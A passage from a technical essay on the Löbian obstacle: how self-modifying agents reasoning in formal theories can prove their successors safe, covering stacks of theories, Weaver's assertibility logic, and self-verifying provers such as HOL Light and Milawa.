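This covers open-ended goals such as "every request eventually gets an answer", as well as the simpler "some agent eventually presses the button". Suppose each agent in such a sequence searches for a proof that a later agent will press the button, stops at an easily calculated time limit, and presses the button if it has found no proof. The reasoning in the story still applies, so E_0 proves that some later agent presses the button. Because E_0 is now sound, one of them does. That agent presses it because the proof that a later agent will do so takes too long to find. A parent may need a very long search to find the numbers that justify its trust, and no easily calculated limit covers all the searches.

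Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh proved that the next step is impossible. Let D be the claim that there is an endless computable sequence of 2-consistent theories, each proving the next one 2-consistent. Their proof shows that D implies its own consistency with the base theory.

1. Suppose D holds, and let the sequence be E_0, E_1, E_2 and so on.
2. "Every theory from E_1 onwards proves the next one 2-consistent" is true. It has the form "for every n there is a proof", with two blocks.
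3. E_0 is 2-consistent, so it is consistent with this statement.
4. E_0 also proves that E_1 is 2-consistent. So E_0 is consistent with the claim that a sequence of the required kind starts at E_1, which means it is consistent with D.
5. E_0 contains the base theory, so the base theory is consistent with D.

The base theory can carry out this reasoning, so the base theory together with D proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this combined theory is inconsistent, so D is false. With 1-consistent theories, line 3 fails, because a 1-consistent theory need only be consistent with true statements that have one block.

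The button story leads to the same boundary. "Some later agent presses the button" means that there is an agent whose theory has no proof of a certain sentence. This has the form "there is an x such that for every y, P(x, y)", and a theory proves only true statements of this form if and only if it is 2-consistent.

Antonio Montalbán and Vladimir Shavrukov asked whether sequences that no program can list might avoid the limit. Łełyk and Walsh show that they can, for every m, though the answer depends on how one describes the sequence in arithmetic. A machine can recognise the axioms of each theory in such a sequence, but no program can list the theories in order. This doesn't help self-modifying agents, because if every agent computes its successor's axioms from its own, the whole sequence is computable.

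### Why endless sequences do not contradict the finiteness of ordinal descents

A theory T_α in the stack gets its new axioms from the levels below α, so we need the ordinal α before we can define T_α. The theories in an endless sequence refer to one another through the diagonal lemma, and their construction uses no ordinals. If we assign them ordinals afterwards to measure their strength, the ordinals eventually stop decreasing, as they do in Christiano and Fallenstein's sequence.

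*A classification of incompleteness statements* (Towsner and Walsh, 2025) uses an intermediate case, a computable ordering that has endless descents but no hyperarithmetic ones. A descent is hyperarithmetic if we could define it in arithmetic or with somewhat stronger notions, such as truth for all sentences of arithmetic. Anyone limited to these means could not define an endless descent, so the ordering would look like an ordinal to them.

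We can build a stack along this ordering, in which the theory at each position contains the soundness schemas for all earlier positions. All the theories are sound, because the ordering has no endless hyperarithmetic descent. If one theory were unsound, one of its axioms would be false, so some earlier theory would be unsound, and so on. By always choosing the earlier unsound theory whose position has the smallest code number, we could define an endless hyperarithmetic descent.

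So there are endless sequences of sound theories in which each proves the full soundness schema of the next, but no program can compute one. If the agents compute their positions in this ordering, the line still ends after finitely many generations.

### Leaving the height unnamed

Fallenstein's other proposal, which also appeared in the 2013 draft, keeps a finite height but gives it no value. We can work out the idea as follows. Add to the language of PA a new symbol κ (kappa), which stands for some whole number, without an axiom to say which. Let K be PA together with one axiom for each formula φ:

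if κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ−1).

Every theorem of K is true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms assert nothing, so the theorems of K are true for κ = 0. If κ is 1, the new axioms assert only that these theorems hold for 0, which we have just shown. The case κ = 2 follows from the case κ = 1, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't make K inconsistent, because the new axioms don't allow the step from "K proves φ(κ)" to φ(κ).

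Suppose an agent's goal is that nothing should ever go wrong, and that we can check this step by step. The agent performs an act b only if K proves:

for every m, if κ ≥ 7 + m, then after b nothing goes wrong for the next m steps.

Such a theorem is true for every value of κ, including arbitrarily large ones, so nothing ever goes wrong. An agent can also approve a successor that uses the same theory and rule. To see why, suppose κ ≥ 7 + m. If m is 0, there is nothing to prove. If m is positive, then κ−1 ≥ 7 + (m−1). The successor has a proof in K for whatever act it performs, and by the new axioms the conclusion holds for κ−1, so nothing goes wrong in the m−1 steps after the successor acts. The parent must also show that the step it uses to build the successor is harmless, and that step brings the total to m.

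The number 7 determines how much mathematics the agents can use. Assuming κ ≥ 7, K proves exactly the same sentences of ordinary arithmetic as T_7, so every generation can use the strength of T_7. Weaver similarly describes the two constructions in the draft as endless lines of agents whose deductive power never falls below a level set at the start.

In a transfinite version, κ stands for an ordinal, and under the new axioms whatever K proves of κ holds for every smaller ordinal. We can then replace 7 with a level such as ω or ε_0, and the parent's proof hardly changes. The programmers must still choose that level in advance, but it no longer limits the number of generations.

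Whether strength falls depends on what the agents have to prove. Suppose the rule requires only a proof that if κ ≥ 7, the goal eventually comes about. From the successor's proof, the parent can then conclude only that the goal comes about if κ−1 ≥ 7, that is, if κ ≥ 8. The parent must also cover κ = 7, so it can approve only a successor whose rule uses 6 instead of 7. The line of agents is then an ordinary finite stack again. Fallenstein also described a way of formalising the proposal in which strength decreases with each generation.

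The programmers can conclude from outside that nothing ever goes wrong, but K cannot draw this conclusion for its agents in general. Similarly, according to *Self-referential theories* (2020), an idealised machine that knows only truths cannot know both that it is truthful and which program it is. But William Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved, that it can know that it is truthful and that it is some program or other.

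### Assertible instead of true

Weaver changes what a proof has to establish. He adds to arithmetic a predicate J, where J(A) means that A is assertible, or that there is a perfect justification for A. His axioms include A → J(A) but not J(A) → A, and they let J pass through "and", "or" and "for every". The logic is also weaker than usual, since it does not assume "A or not A" for sentences that contain J.

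Both omissions are necessary. Let L be a sentence that asserts that L is not assertible. If L holds, then J(L) holds by the axiom A → J(A), which contradicts L, so L is false. If the system also had J(L) → L, then J(L) would be false too, but that is what L asserts, so the system would be inconsistent. If the system instead had "J(L) or not J(L)", it would prove J(0 = 1).

With these axioms, and one more stating that all the others are assertible, the system proves that all its theorems are assertible. In particular, it proves that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because the system cannot prove that it is consistent. Weaver shows that if the arithmetical axioms are true, the system proves no false sentence A of arithmetic, nor J(A), J(J(A)), and so on. Consistent arithmetical axioms aren't enough to guarantee this. For example,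 if the arithmetical axioms are those of PA plus the false sentence ¬Con(PA), the system proves J(0 = 1).

He then lets an agent act on a proof of J(A) whenever it may act on a proof of A. This solves the problems that simpler changes to the rule did not. The system derives J(A) from "A or □A". It also derives "for every n, J(A(n))" from "for every n, □A(n)", and then derives J("for every n, A(n)").

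Successors that act on their own remain a problem, because every delegation adds a J. If a successor acts on a proof that the goal will come about, its parent can prove only that this is assertible, and the grandparent only that it is assertible that it is assertible. To let delegation continue, Weaver adds infinitely many constants κ_1, κ_2, κ_3, ..., with the axioms κ_1 = κ_2 + 1, κ_2 = κ_3 + 1 and so on. The i-th agent must prove that its act leads to the goal with κ_i copies of J in front. The parent reasons that its successor will act on a proof of the goal with κ_2 copies of J. What the successor proves is assertible, which adds one more J and gives the κ_1 copies that the parent's own rule requires.

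These equations cause no contradiction in arithmetic, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and we can satisfy those by taking κ_1 large enough. But no whole numbers satisfy them all, because the values would decrease forever. Weaver suggests thinking of κ_1 as some unspecified very large number, admits that the system is nonstandard, and thinks it unlikely that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

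He assumes without proof that his soundness result carries over to the system with the constants, which is a serious gap. The result covers a definite number of copies of J, and κ_1 is not a definite number. The rule also does not prevent procrastination. A parent must know that its successor will take some action, but that action may be to activate a third agent, which activates a fourth, and so on, and the goal may never be achieved.

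Weaver also mentions the more cautious option of letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may change.

### Theories that prove their own consistency

Some theories much weaker than PA are not subject to Gödel's theorem. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, studies theories with an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the other axioms together with itself. Stephen Kleene had shown how to write such an axiom, but adding it to an ordinary theory usually makes the theory inconsistent.

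Willard's theories remain consistent because they leave out basic facts about arithmetic. Some of them assume that any two numbers have a sum but not that any two have a product. These can prove their own consistency under a restricted method of proof that doesn't allow the usual step from A and A → B to B. A theory that proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs essentially cannot even assume that every number has a successor. Such theories can still prove all of PA's theorems of the form "for every x, P(x)", if we express addition and multiplication as relations between three numbers.

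An agent could hardly use these theories to approve successors. The argument that a consistent theory approves only safe acts relied on the theory being able to prove, by calculation, any failure that an act leads to. The number that codes this proof is much larger than the number of the step at which the failure occurs, and a theory that cannot prove that multiplication always gives a result cannot in general prove that so large a number exists.

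## Why was a limited number of self-modifications judged unsatisfying?

The people who introduced the finite stack did not recommend it. In their 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff compare its falling levels to a telomere, a stretch of DNA at the end of a chromosome that in most human cells gets shorter with each division until the cell stops dividing. Fallenstein and Soares write that a solution with seven rewrites "does not seem particularly satisfactory", though it might lead to better ones. They also call it undesirable to let a Gödel machine rewrite itself only into machines with weaker theories. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport write that research on agents that must prove their acts good "faced serious obstacles" because of Löb's theorem.

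The programmers can make the number as large as they like, so the problem is not that seven is too small.

### Levels are cheap

Suppose each agent in a line hands over to a successor after one nanosecond, and the line lasts ten billion years. It then has about 3 × 10^26 generations, so the first agent must start at a level whose number has 27 digits. If the handovers came once every Planck time, the shortest interval that physicists usually consider meaningful, the number would have 61 digits, which still fits on one line of a program.

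Using a high level also takes little computation. One short program recognises the axioms of every T_n when given n. Each added axiom includes the number of the lower level it is about, so even at level 3 × 10^26 the program only has to compare two 27-digit numbers. The parent's approval proof at that level is the same as at level 7, except in the few places where the successor's level appears.

Starting at a high level is no riskier for the programmers, because the argument that the axioms are true is the same for every level.

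The comparison with a telomere therefore holds only in part. Programmers can choose the agent's starting level with almost no effort, whereas a cell cannot choose the length of its telomeres. Some cells contain an enzyme, telomerase, that lengthens telomeres again, but the agent has nothing like it. An agent that has reached T_3 cannot approve a successor in T_7, even if the programmers offer to build it, because the agent would have to prove in T_3 that T_7 is sound. The programmers would have to raise the level without the agent's approval.

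Fallenstein and Soares count an unchanged agent as its own successor, so decisions to change nothing also count toward the limit. An agent in T_7 could make only a handful of decisions in its whole existence. An agent with a 27-digit level could make one at every step of a one-gigahertz processor for ten billion years.

### Depth is limited, breadth is not

An agent at level n can build many successors at level n−1 in a single act. The proof that approves one successor covers all of its acts, and the same proof does this for every successor in a batch. The levels therefore limit the length of each line of descent but not the number of agents.

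If an agent in T_7 builds ten successors in T_6 and moves to T_6 itself, and all eleven then do the same one level lower, and so on, the seventh generation has 11^7, or 19,487,171, members. If an agent starts at level 266, and it and its copies each make just one copy per generation, it can have more descendants than there are atoms in the observable universe, which physicists estimate at about 10^80.

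Levels run out only in long sequences of decisions in which each agent relies on the judgement of the next, so work that many agents can share uses few levels.

But the agents in a batch share the same world, and Safe(b) is a claim about everything that happens after b, including what the other agents do. An agent may therefore need to know how its siblings will behave before it can prove anything about its own actions, and its siblings reason at the same level as it does.

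### Agents at the same level cannot trust each other

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, run the same program, which reasons in T_5, and arrive at opposite ends of a narrow bridge. A can prove that crossing is safe only if it can prove that B will not drive onto the bridge at the wrong moment. A reads B's program and proves that B will cross only if T_5 proves that crossing is safe. To conclude that B will cross only if crossing really is safe, A would need the soundness schema of T_5, which T_5 itself lacks. B is in the same position, so both robots wait.

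If the programmers move B down to T_4, A can trust B, but B still cannot trust A. No choice of theories makes the trust mutual, because two consistent theories that include PA cannot each prove the other sound.

1. T proves S sound, so T proves Con(S).
2. S can check this proof by calculation, so S proves □_T Con(S).
3. S proves T sound, so S proves Con(S).

S is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and so is T by the same argument. The argument also works for a circle of any length, such as one in which A trusts B, B trusts C and C trusts A. Any group of such agents must therefore be ranked so that each trusts only those below it, and adding levels doesn't remove this restriction.

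The robots can still share theorems if each announces only what it has proved in T_4. Both have the soundness schema of T_4, so each can believe the other's announcements. But if B uses an announced lemma to derive something new, it does so in T_5 and may not announce the result. The robots can get round this by attaching a level to each announcement. A lemma that A has proved in T_0 gets level 0, a result that relies on that announcement gets level 1, and so on up to level 4. The robots can then build on one another's announcements only finitely many times, though the programmers can make that number as large as they like.

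No such arrangement works for actions. Suppose each robot judges the other in T_5 but acts only on proofs in T_4. A can then prove that whatever B does is safe, but it cannot act on this result because the proof is in T_5.

This objection to the stack holds, but only when one agent has to rely on whatever the other may prove in future. If both programs contain the rule that the robot from the north crosses first, each robot can read the rule and prove directly that the other will follow it. The same difficulty affects all agents that reason in consistent theories of this kind, since the three lines above apply to them too.

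### An agent that reads its own program

Fallenstein and Soares wanted an agent to be able to justify a successor of its own design with the same argument its programmers used to justify the design. An agent in the stack cannot do this. Suppose an agent in T_7 finds a copy of its own program, which contains the number 7 as a setting. It cannot prove that the copy is safe to run unless it changes the 7 to a 6.

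The agent approves only the weaker program, which uses T_6, though nothing about the two programs justifies the difference. The theorems of T_7 are as true as those of T_6, and the program that uses T_7 may find useful acts that the other one misses.

Suppose the agent must choose between switching itself off and running on unchanged. If switching off is the fallback, the agent can't find the proof it needs to run on unchanged, so it must step down a level or switch off. If running on is the fallback, it needs no proof to do so, but it must prove that any other act is at least as good. As with the Gödel machine, it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent and that running on will lead it to the best possible act. So it runs on and can hardly justify doing anything else. In both cases the programmers' choice of fallback determines what the agent does, and the agent's reasoning about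 its own merits plays no part.

The practical effect of this is tiny, one level out of perhaps 10^26, and nothing unsafe follows from it. It is therefore a weak objection to using the stack, but a strong objection to treating the stack as a model of how a careful reasoner thinks about itself, because the agent's judgements don't follow the relevant reasons.

### Four demands in the 2013 draft

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a reasoner to do more than never approve a bad act. Four of the requirements in their draft are relevant to the finite stack of theories.

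One reason is that a line of successors should be able to continue forever without the agents' reasoning falling below some fixed strength. The stack maintains that strength, because every descendant can prove all the theorems of T_0, and T_0 can be as strong as ZFC. But it does not let the line continue forever, whatever ordinal the first agent starts from.

The draft also calls for naturalistic trust, meaning that an agent should be able to use theorems from a machine it finds in its surroundings if the machine reasons in the same theory. Suppose the agent has established that a machine displays a sentence only after proving it in T_7. The agent can believe the display if it reasons in T_8, but if it reasons in T_7, it has to obtain the proof and check every line, even though the machine is as reliable as the agent itself. The agent can choose a lower level for an assistant it builds, but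 it can't choose the level of a machine it finds.

Weaver's rule that a proof of □A permits whatever a proof of A permits already handles the simplest cases. We can extend this permission to □□A, □□□A and so on. But if the other machine follows the same extended rule, it may display A after proving A with any number of boxes in front. The agent then knows only that A is provable with some number k of boxes, while the rule requires a specific k. The agent can use the result if the machine displays k along with A, but to pass the result on, the agent must display a larger number, such as k + 1.

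All the machines in such a chain can reason in the same theory, so the chain loses no strength. But it needs a number that shows how far back somebody proved the theorem. A parable from an online discussion of the draft illustrates why. A mathematician accepts a theorem because her teacher accepted it, and she has verified that her teacher has the same standards as she does. Her teacher accepted it from her own teacher on the same grounds, and so on through an infinite past. None of them has ever proved the theorem. The number rules this out, because a theorem marked 42 leads back to a proof in 42 steps.

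Some quantity has to run out as we trace a claim back to its source. This is not a problem when agents rely on their predecessors, because the quantity can keep growing as the chain gets longer. In the stack, agents rely on their successors, so the quantity has to run out as the chain grows.

The draft's requirement of reflective trust concerns the agent's own reasoning. An agent in T_7 may have a short proof that T_7 proves some sentence A, while the proof of A itself is too long to write down. The agent cannot conclude A from the short proof. But if the long proof uses only the axioms of T_5, the agent can conclude A from the soundness schema of T_5. The long proofs that an agent is likely to need are mostly calculations, which PA can carry out, so the stack meets this requirement in nearly all practical cases.

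The remaining demand is that whenever a theory proves "for every n, □φ(n)", it should also prove "for every n, φ(n)". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether a theory could have this property, and Weaver proved that no consistent theory that includes PA does. The stack's failure to meet this demand in full is therefore no reason to prefer another such theory. Each level of the stack does have the property with respect to the level below, because the soundness schema of T_n turns "for every k, □_n φ(k)" into "for every k, φ(k)".

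### What would a reasonable person accept?

Years before he wrote about self-modifying machines, Weaver gave an argument in *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0* that explains much of the dissatisfaction with the stack. He was disputing Feferman and Schütte's claim that someone with a predicativist view of sets can reach every ordinal below Γ_0 but not Γ_0 itself.

Suppose we can show that a reasonable person would accept each statement in some set. Then that person should be able to see this too, and could also assert, for example, that the statements in the set are consistent with one another. So the set did not include everything the person would accept.

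Weaver considers several ways out. The person may reject infinite sets, or may speak a language that can't express the consistency of the set. The person may also see that each statement has an acceptable proof but be unable to accept all of the statements. Weaver finds it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs that would stop someone at this point.

The ordinals γ_0 = 1 and γ_(n+1) = φ_(γ_n)(0) increase towards Γ_0. The predicativist is supposed to be able to prove, for each γ_n, that an ordering of that length has no endless descent. The step from γ_n to γ_(n+1) is essentially the same for every n, so someone who understands induction on the whole numbers should be able to conclude that all these orderings are free of endless descents. It follows that an ordering of length Γ_0 is too.

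Kreisel argued that the predicativist can accept each step but not the general principle behind the steps, because the principle refers to "predicative proof", which is not a predicative notion. Weaver answered that the same reasoning would stop the predicativist from accepting in general that B follows from A and A → B, because that principle refers to predicative truth. In his view, whatever justifies the individual steps also justifies the general principle.

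An agent that acts on proofs is in exactly the position that Weaver found hard to imagine in a person. An agent in T_ω can prove that it proves each finite level sound, but it cannot prove that all of them are sound. Weaver's later theorem shows that this limit isn't specific to T_ω, since every consistent theory of this kind must sometimes prove "for every n, □φ(n)" without proving "for every n, φ(n)". So his earlier argument cannot show that a better theory would free the agent from this limit.

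Anyone who accepts the axioms of T_7 as true has equally good reason to accept those of T_8. In this sense, the programmers' beliefs go beyond any theory that they can recognise as sound. They give the agent one of these theories but leave out their grounds for going further. The agent then refuses to build a successor in T_7, although nobody involved doubts T_7. In this respect, Fallenstein and Soares had good reason to call the stack unsatisfactory, even if it allowed more self-modifications than any machine could use.

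### Replies from critics

Some readers of the draft thought its goal was the wrong one. In online discussions, one suggested that Löb's theorem is a formal way of saying that you can't prove you are not insane. People manage even though they can't certify their own reasoning either.

This reply excuses the agent for being unable to certify itself, but it doesn't justify the inequality between agents. A person does not normally have to trust tomorrow's self less than today's, or an equally competent colleague less than an inferior one. The researchers were also worried about billions of successive self-modifications, and they pointed out that nobody makes that many changes to their own brain. Our success with ordinary judgement is therefore weak evidence that it would survive so many changes.

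The reader who made the remark about insanity also asked why the agent can't prove that if it is reliable, its successor is too. Suppose the agent performs b whenever T proves Con(T) → Safe(b). T proves this exactly when T + Con(T) proves Safe(b), so the agent has only moved up to a stronger theory. If the successor follows the same rule, the parent needs T + Con(T) to be consistent, but it has assumed only that T is, so the proposal gains one generation. If the agent instead assumes that everything it reasons with is consistent, including this assumption, its theory is inconsistent.

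A researcher with experience in program verification made a more substantial criticism, arguing that the framework itself creates the obstacle. The agent chooses its own rewrites, so it can choose ones that are easy to analyse. It can group the states of the world into a finite number of classes, list every possible transition between them in a table, and check every entry.

Suppose the temperature in a tank must never exceed 90 degrees and can rise by at most 10 degrees between checks. A new controller turns the heater on only below 80 degrees, and the tank never gets warmer while the heater is off. If the tank is below 80 at one check, it can reach at most 90 by the next, and if it is between 80 and 90, it cannot get warmer. This shows that the new controller is safe without inferring that a statement is true from the fact that T proves it. An agent can approve such rewrites one after another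 without using up any levels.

The researchers accepted that methods like this work but doubted that they would go far enough. They imagined a first system building a second, and so on, until the millionth uses design principles that the first does not understand. The first system can't list what the millionth will do. It can only reason that each system builds safe successors because its predecessor made sure of it. The researchers admitted that they had only toy models, because at the time nobody could write down a general AI that rewrote itself.

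Both sides are right about the cases they have in mind. A table is enough for a successor that chooses among acts the parent can classify in advance, but not for one that must invent the next design and prove it safe. How much the Löbian obstacle matters in practice depends on how many rewrites produce the second kind of successor, and the draft has no evidence about this.

Finally, a critic proposed a chain of trust that starts with a first author, who proves theorems in a fixed theory. Each later person accepts as an axiom what the previous person has established. The chain is sound and can grow forever, but the critic recognised that it doesn't fit the draft's problem, in which an agent has to trust an unlimited number of successors.

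We can adapt the idea by treating the programmers as the first authors. They trust T, so they can give the agent two rules:

- perform an ordinary act b if T proves Safe(b);
- build a program if T proves that the program acts only under these two rules.

Safe(b) must now concern only what happens before the next act, such as whether the temperature stays at or below 90 degrees and whether the off switch still works. If the theorems of T are true, every ordinary act in the line is safe, however long the line becomes, and no agent has to move to a weaker theory. The second rule also covers new designs, but the proof may be hard to find for the kind that Fallenstein and Soares mention, which is spread over many computers with no single part acting as the agent.

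For goals of the form "this never happens", the critic's idea therefore removes the limit. But the agent builds its successor because the rules permit it, without ever proving that doing so is safe. This means it can't use the safety of its successors as a step in a longer argument, such as one showing that the tank will never overheat or that building a successor is better than keeping the old controller. The rules also allow every agent in the line to build the next one and do nothing else, so they cannot guarantee that a task ever gets done.

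## Do proof-checking programs that verify themselves need such a stack?

A proof checker accepts a formula only when given a valid proof of it. Some proof checkers replace parts of themselves based on proofs, much as a self-modifying agent would. Engineers rely on these programs to verify software, so there is good reason to prove the checkers themselves correct. Proving that whatever a checker accepts is true takes a stronger theory, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, just as it does for the agents. But a prover called Milawa repeatedly replaces its own checker without using a stronger theory, because it only requires a proof of something weaker.

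### HOL Light and its own logic

HOL Light is a prover for higher-order logic (HOL), in which every object has a type and formulas can be about functions and properties as well as numbers. Only its kernel, about 400 lines of code, can create theorems. In 2006 Harrison used HOL Light itself to prove a detailed model of this kernel correct, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*. HOL cannot prove its own consistency, so he added one axiom to HOL to prove that HOL is consistent, and used HOL without the extra axiom to prove that HOL minus its axiom of infinity is consistent.

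The two results differ in how large the types have to be. HOL starts from a type of truth values, which has two members, and a type of "individuals", and it forms the type of all functions from any type to any type. The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many individuals. Without it, we can suppose there is only one. There are then 4 functions from truth values to truth values, 16 functions from those 4 to truth values, and 65,536 functions from those 16 to truth values. Every type is finite, so all of them fit inside the whole numbers, and HOL with the axiom can describe this model completely.

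With the axiom of infinity, the types built from the individuals have larger and larger infinite sizes, and HOL cannot prove that any single set is big enough for all of them. Harrison's extra axiom provides such a set. It is larger than the set of whole numbers, and whenever a set is smaller than it, the collection of all that set's subsets is smaller too. The axiom is modest, since the set theory ZF proves that a set like this exists.

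Harrison thought the result without infinity was more useful than it looks. Almost all the bugs in HOL provers had involved renaming variables, and they led to a contradiction whether or not one assumed infinitely many individuals. For example, suppose a function ignores its input, a truth value x, and returns a different variable of unspecified type, also named x. If we choose truth values as that type and rename nothing, the function returns its input instead. A bug in HOL Light could in principle have produced the proof of its own correctness, but Isabelle, a prover with a different internal design, can check the same proof.

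Harrison's model left out the rules for defining new constants and types. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added them in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. They also produced a kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a formally defined meaning, and proved that it follows the rules. They made their theorems conditional on some relation behaving like membership in Zermelo's set theory, instead of adding an axiom. Without the axiom of infinity, one can define such a relation in HOL itself. For example, the number n can count as a member of the number m when the n-th binary digit of m, counting from 0 on the right, is 1. The number 5, which is 101 in binary, is then the set with members 0 and 2.

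Kumar and colleagues point out that Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of consistency but not a proof of soundness as they define it. HOL can prove that every theorem of HOL holds in all models of HOL. It cannot prove that HOL has a model, and without one the soundness claim would be trivially true. An agent also has to know that what its successor proves is true of the actual world.

### From "HOL proves it" to "it is so"

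Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, obtained this step by assuming an inaccessible cardinal. Their software runs in HOL4, another HOL prover. It takes a sentence φ and produces the theorem:

if there is an inaccessible cardinal larger than the type of individuals, and HOL proves φ, then φ.

If HOL proves a sentence, the soundness result implies that the sentence holds in every model. The software builds one particular model inside the inaccessible cardinal, with a faithful copy of every constant and type that φ mentions, and proves that φ holds in this model exactly when φ is true. The sentence φ must not mention the type that contains the model, because that type cannot have a copy inside itself. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the work ran into difficulties that were not obvious from the theory, mostly because HOL allows theorems about an unspecified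 type.

The proof of φ may use only the ordinary axioms of HOL, not the assumption about an inaccessible cardinal. We could take φ to be "if there is an inaccessible cardinal, then ψ", but the software then yields ψ only if we assume two inaccessible cardinals, one larger than the other. In general, what HOL proves from n nested inaccessible cardinals is true if there are n + 1. Similarly, in the stack of sets, a parent always assumes one more model than its child.

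### Counting cardinals along a line of updates

Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate the count with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. A simple safeguard is to require a proof that the new version behaves safely until the next replacement, and to check that it either keeps the code that handles replacements, including the proof checker, unchanged or leaves it out. This is a strict form of the two rules that give a proposed program an easier test than an ordinary act. However many updates follow, the designers need to establish only once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that valid proofs have true conclusions.

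A more liberal system would also let an update change the code that handles replacements. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only if HOL proves:

for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

Suppose the designers have checked that the first version, v_0, behaves safely as long as it installs nothing. They can then show that it is safe for t + 1 updates if there are t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals.

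1. If v_0 installs v, then HOL proves the statement above about v.
2. By the reflection principle, which uses up one of the t + 1 cardinals, Safe(t, v) is true.
3. This holds for every v that v_0 might install, so v_0 is safe for t + 1 updates.

Each update uses up one cardinal and leaves one fewer update to account for, so the requirement has the same form for every version. A later version can therefore justify its successor by the same argument in the same theory, and the updates can continue forever. Fallenstein's theory with the unspecified height κ works in much the same way.

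The designers still have to believe at the start that for every t there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar derive this from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind that set theorists quite often assume exists. A weaker assumption would be enough, namely that some inaccessible cardinal has infinitely many others below it, since this gives t of them for every t.

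HOL also doesn't need inaccessible cardinals, as Fallenstein and Kumar note. A set like the one in Harrison's axiom is enough for a model of HOL, and ZFC proves that there is an endless series of ever larger sets of this kind. A version of the scheme that counted these sets instead should therefore need no assumption beyond ZFC. The paper left the self-modifying system for later work, and MIRI announced toy models of agents in HOL as the next goal.

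### Why a reflection rule needs levels

In 1990, Stuart Allen, Robert Constable and colleagues described a rule in the prover Nuprl for inferring φ from a proof that φ is provable. As Fallenstein and Kumar explain, each use of the rule carries a level. For example, a use at level 5 requires a proof that φ is provable using the rule only at levels below 5.

Without levels, such a rule would make the theory inconsistent. Let R be a theory that has the rule for its own proofs, and let □ stand for provability in R.

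1. If R proves □φ, then by the rule R proves φ. R can establish this about itself, so R proves □□φ → □φ.
2. By Löb's theorem, with □φ in place of A, R proves □φ.
3. By the rule, R proves φ, and φ could be any sentence.

With the levels in place, the rule adds no new theorems to a sound theory, for the same reason that Parikh's rule adds none. If a sound theory proves that φ is provable at a lower level, then φ is provable there. The levels in Nuprl stop the rule from referring to itself. Earlier designs with levels of reflection include those of Martin Davis and Jacob Schwartz in 1979 and Todd Knoblock and Robert Constable in 1986.

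Sergei Artemov proposed explicit reflection as an alternative, which needs no levels because it concerns one particular proof at a time. For each number n, a theory T that includes Peano arithmetic proves "if n codes a proof of φ in T, then φ". If n does code such a proof, T proves φ anyway. If it does not, T proves this by calculation, and the implication holds because its condition is false. A checker can use explicit reflection as long as somebody can write the proof down. It doesn't help an agent with a successor, because the successor will find its proofs later. The agent would need one statement covering all n, which is □φ → φ again.

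### Milawa replaces its checker

Jared Davis built the Milawa theorem prover for his doctorate. In *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009), he asked whether one can establish in advance that a useful prover accepts only theorems. Useful provers rewrite formulas, split them into cases and look for inductions, so they are large programs with many places for bugs. A simple checker that inspects every small step is much easier to trust.

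Davis started with a simple checker, A, and wrote a series of more capable ones, B, C and so on. According to his website, Kookamara, he used A to verify B, B to verify C, and so on up to the last, which is a full theorem prover. The prover also found the proofs about all the others and wrote them out in a form that A could check. The proofs cover about 13,000 theorems and take up 8 gigabytes, and checking them took 16 hours.

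Let T be the theory whose proofs A checks, and let □φ now mean that T proves φ. The proof about B has to establish, for every formula φ:

if B accepts φ, then □φ.

Davis calls this soundness, but it is weaker than the claim that everything B accepts is true. Moore, in *Milawa*, describes it more exactly as faithfulness to a trusted proof checker. Whenever B accepts a formula, there is a proof of it that A would accept given enough time and memory, and nobody has to write that proof down.

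An agent can also prove that its successor accepts only what T proves. The Löbian obstacle arises only when the agent tries to infer Safe(b) from "T proves Safe(b)". Milawa can replace its checker without that inference. The claim that the new checker, B, accepts only what T proves is about programs and proofs, so T can prove it without assuming that T's theorems are true. Since B still accepts only theorems of T, the next replacement needs the same kind of proof in the same theory, and no number of replacements requires a stronger theory.

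The theory therefore never grows. The test would allow it to shrink, since a checker that rejected every formula would pass, but Davis's checkers extend A, so no theorems are lost. Milawa gains shorter proofs, as with Parikh's rule. Fallenstein and Kumar report that Harrison's 1995 survey of such methods found no evidence that they had ever made an infeasible proof technique feasible, though the speed-up could be significant. Fallenstein and Kumar add that a more recent library for reflection was instrumental in the computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem.

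Fallenstein and Kumar also suggest an extensible version of HOL with a different test, which requires a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true. This test could admit a checker that accepts truths the old one could not prove, such as the consistency of HOL, provided that the proof may assume enough inaccessible cardinals, an assumption that Milawa avoids.

### What Milawa takes on trust

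Milawa's test fails if T proves false statements about what T can prove. Take T to be PA with the false axiom ¬Con(PA), our earlier example of a consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency. T then proves that every formula is provable in T. Let B be a checker that accepts everything. T proves that whatever B accepts is provable in T, so B passes the test. The new checker then accepts 0 = 1, which the old checker would never have done.

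To rule this out, we need to know that when T proves "there is a proof of φ", such a proof exists. This holds if T is 1-consistent. This condition is much weaker than full soundness, but T still cannot prove that it meets it. The assurance has to come from a stronger theory or from the people who chose T.

Myreen and Davis, in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, use HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel, 2,000 lines of Lisp, is faithful to the logic. They combine this with an earlier proof about the machine code that runs Lisp programs to show that Milawa, running on that code, prints only true statements. Kumar and colleagues note that Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL, so the proof needs no extra assumption about sets.

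The verification of Milawa goes one step down in strength, from HOL to Milawa's logic. The people who verified Milawa took this step once, outside the system, and it covers every later replacement of the checker.

### A split rule of action

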